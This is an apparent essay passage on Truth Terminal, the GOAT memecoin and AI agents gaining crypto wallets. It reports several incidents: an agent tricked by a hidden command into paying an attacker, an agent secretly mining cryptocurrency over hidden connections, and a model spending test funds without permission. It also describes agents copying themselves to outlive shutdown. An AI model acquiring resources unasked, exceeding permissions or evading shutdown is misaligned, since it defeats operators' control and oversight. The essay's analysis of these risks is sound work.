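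GOAT's price could rise without the model understanding money or wanting it. The rise was self-fulfilling, like a bank run, in which a rumour that a bank is about to fail sends its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The bot promised to manifest Goatseus Maximus, a reader made the coin, and other people bought it because the joke seemed to be coming true. The rising price gave journalists a story about an AI getting rich, which attracted more buyers and made the AI richer on paper.

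This is a good description, but it is weaker as an explanation because people apply it only to the predictions that came true. Truth Terminal also predicted that Ayrey would become prime minister of New Zealand, announced a plan to buy Andreessen, and posted about a TRUTH token that never appeared. Nobody calls these hyperstitions, because nobody acted on them. A stranger could fulfil the GOAT prediction in a few minutes for less than $2. If that's why it worked, then some of the predictions will come true whenever a model posts large numbers of them to an audience of speculators, mostly those that are cheap to fulfil and that someone can profit from.

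Shanahan and Singler also discuss a slower loop, in which language models learn from stories about AI, and those stories supply the characters that the models can play. Some people in Ayrey's circle therefore want to fill the internet with stories about kind AIs, so that future models will learn to be kind. Ayrey uses "hyperstition" as a verb in this sense, and told Agnew that he'd like to see "several trillion really aspirational tokens" put out into the world. Tokens here are fragments of text, not coins. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion of them.

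The same mechanism would work for stories that set a worse example. Thousands of articles now describe a bot that asked a billionaire for money and got it, and developers will train later models on many of them. A future model that asks its users for funding might be reasoning about what it needs, or it might be playing a part it learned from Truth Terminal. It would be hard to tell which from the request alone.

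### What agents can do in 2026

Sceptics in 2024 pointed out that Truth Terminal only posted on X and had no way to open an account on a cryptocurrency site. That was true of the bot at the time, but it isn't true of agents in 2026. As early as October 2024, Lazar pointed out that Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A crypto wallet doesn't even require an account, and any agent that can run code can create a wallet in under a second.

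Companies have since made it even easier for AI agents to acquire and use money. Marino and Juels describe AgentKit, a set of Coinbase tools that lets agents manage wallets, with the slogan "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". They also describe x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents directly in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, offers a "Token Launcher" that creates memecoins, manages the trading pool and runs viral campaigns, work that took an anonymous coin maker, a crowd of traders and Truth Terminal in October 2024.

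*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the change as a move from a stage where AI helps interpret information while humans or scripts still control what happens to one where agents sign transactions and pay others themselves. Truth Terminal was at the earlier stage, and many agents are now at the later one.

Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. People tried a similar trick on Truth Terminal and got nothing because, unlike those agents, it had no key to misuse.

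*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns against calling AI agents autonomous just because they have wallets. It distinguishes intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides only automation, meaning that the agent can make payments without a human approving each one, while its operator can still switch off the server. By these definitions, Truth Terminal had some intelligence autonomy, since Ayrey couldn't predict what it would write, but it had no execution autonomy and its payments weren't automated.

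The distinction is a good one, but automation alone can do a lot of damage. Switching off a server prevents further payments, but most blockchain payments already made can't be reversed. An agent that can spend without approval could pay for a copy of itself on somebody else's server before its operator noticed. Qu and colleagues define their Level 3 by this kind of copying, which means that shutting down one machine no longer stops the agent. They wrote in April 2026 that no agent was yet fully self-sovereign, meaning able to pay its own way, survive shutdowns and adapt without human help. Part of their evidence was a 2025 result that the best agents could complete only 2.5% of a set of realistic freelance jobs. Agents have improved so much since then that this figure is no longer a useful guide to what they can earn.

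An agent with a wallet would differ from Truth Terminal on control, and could easily differ on spending, but the question about its aims would remain. Commercial agents often don't help answer it, because an agent that makes money after being told to has followed an instruction. According to the risk argument, systems will seek resources when their instructions are about something else, so the relevant incidents are ones in which nobody asked them to. Marino and Juels mention one, in which researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a research model had spent test-network funds without permission in order to finish a coding task, as Dent (2026) reported in *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. Both incidents involved far less money than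 Truth Terminal's wallet, but in each the system took the resources itself, whereas donors who found Truth Terminal amusing gave it money and Ayrey approved its posts.
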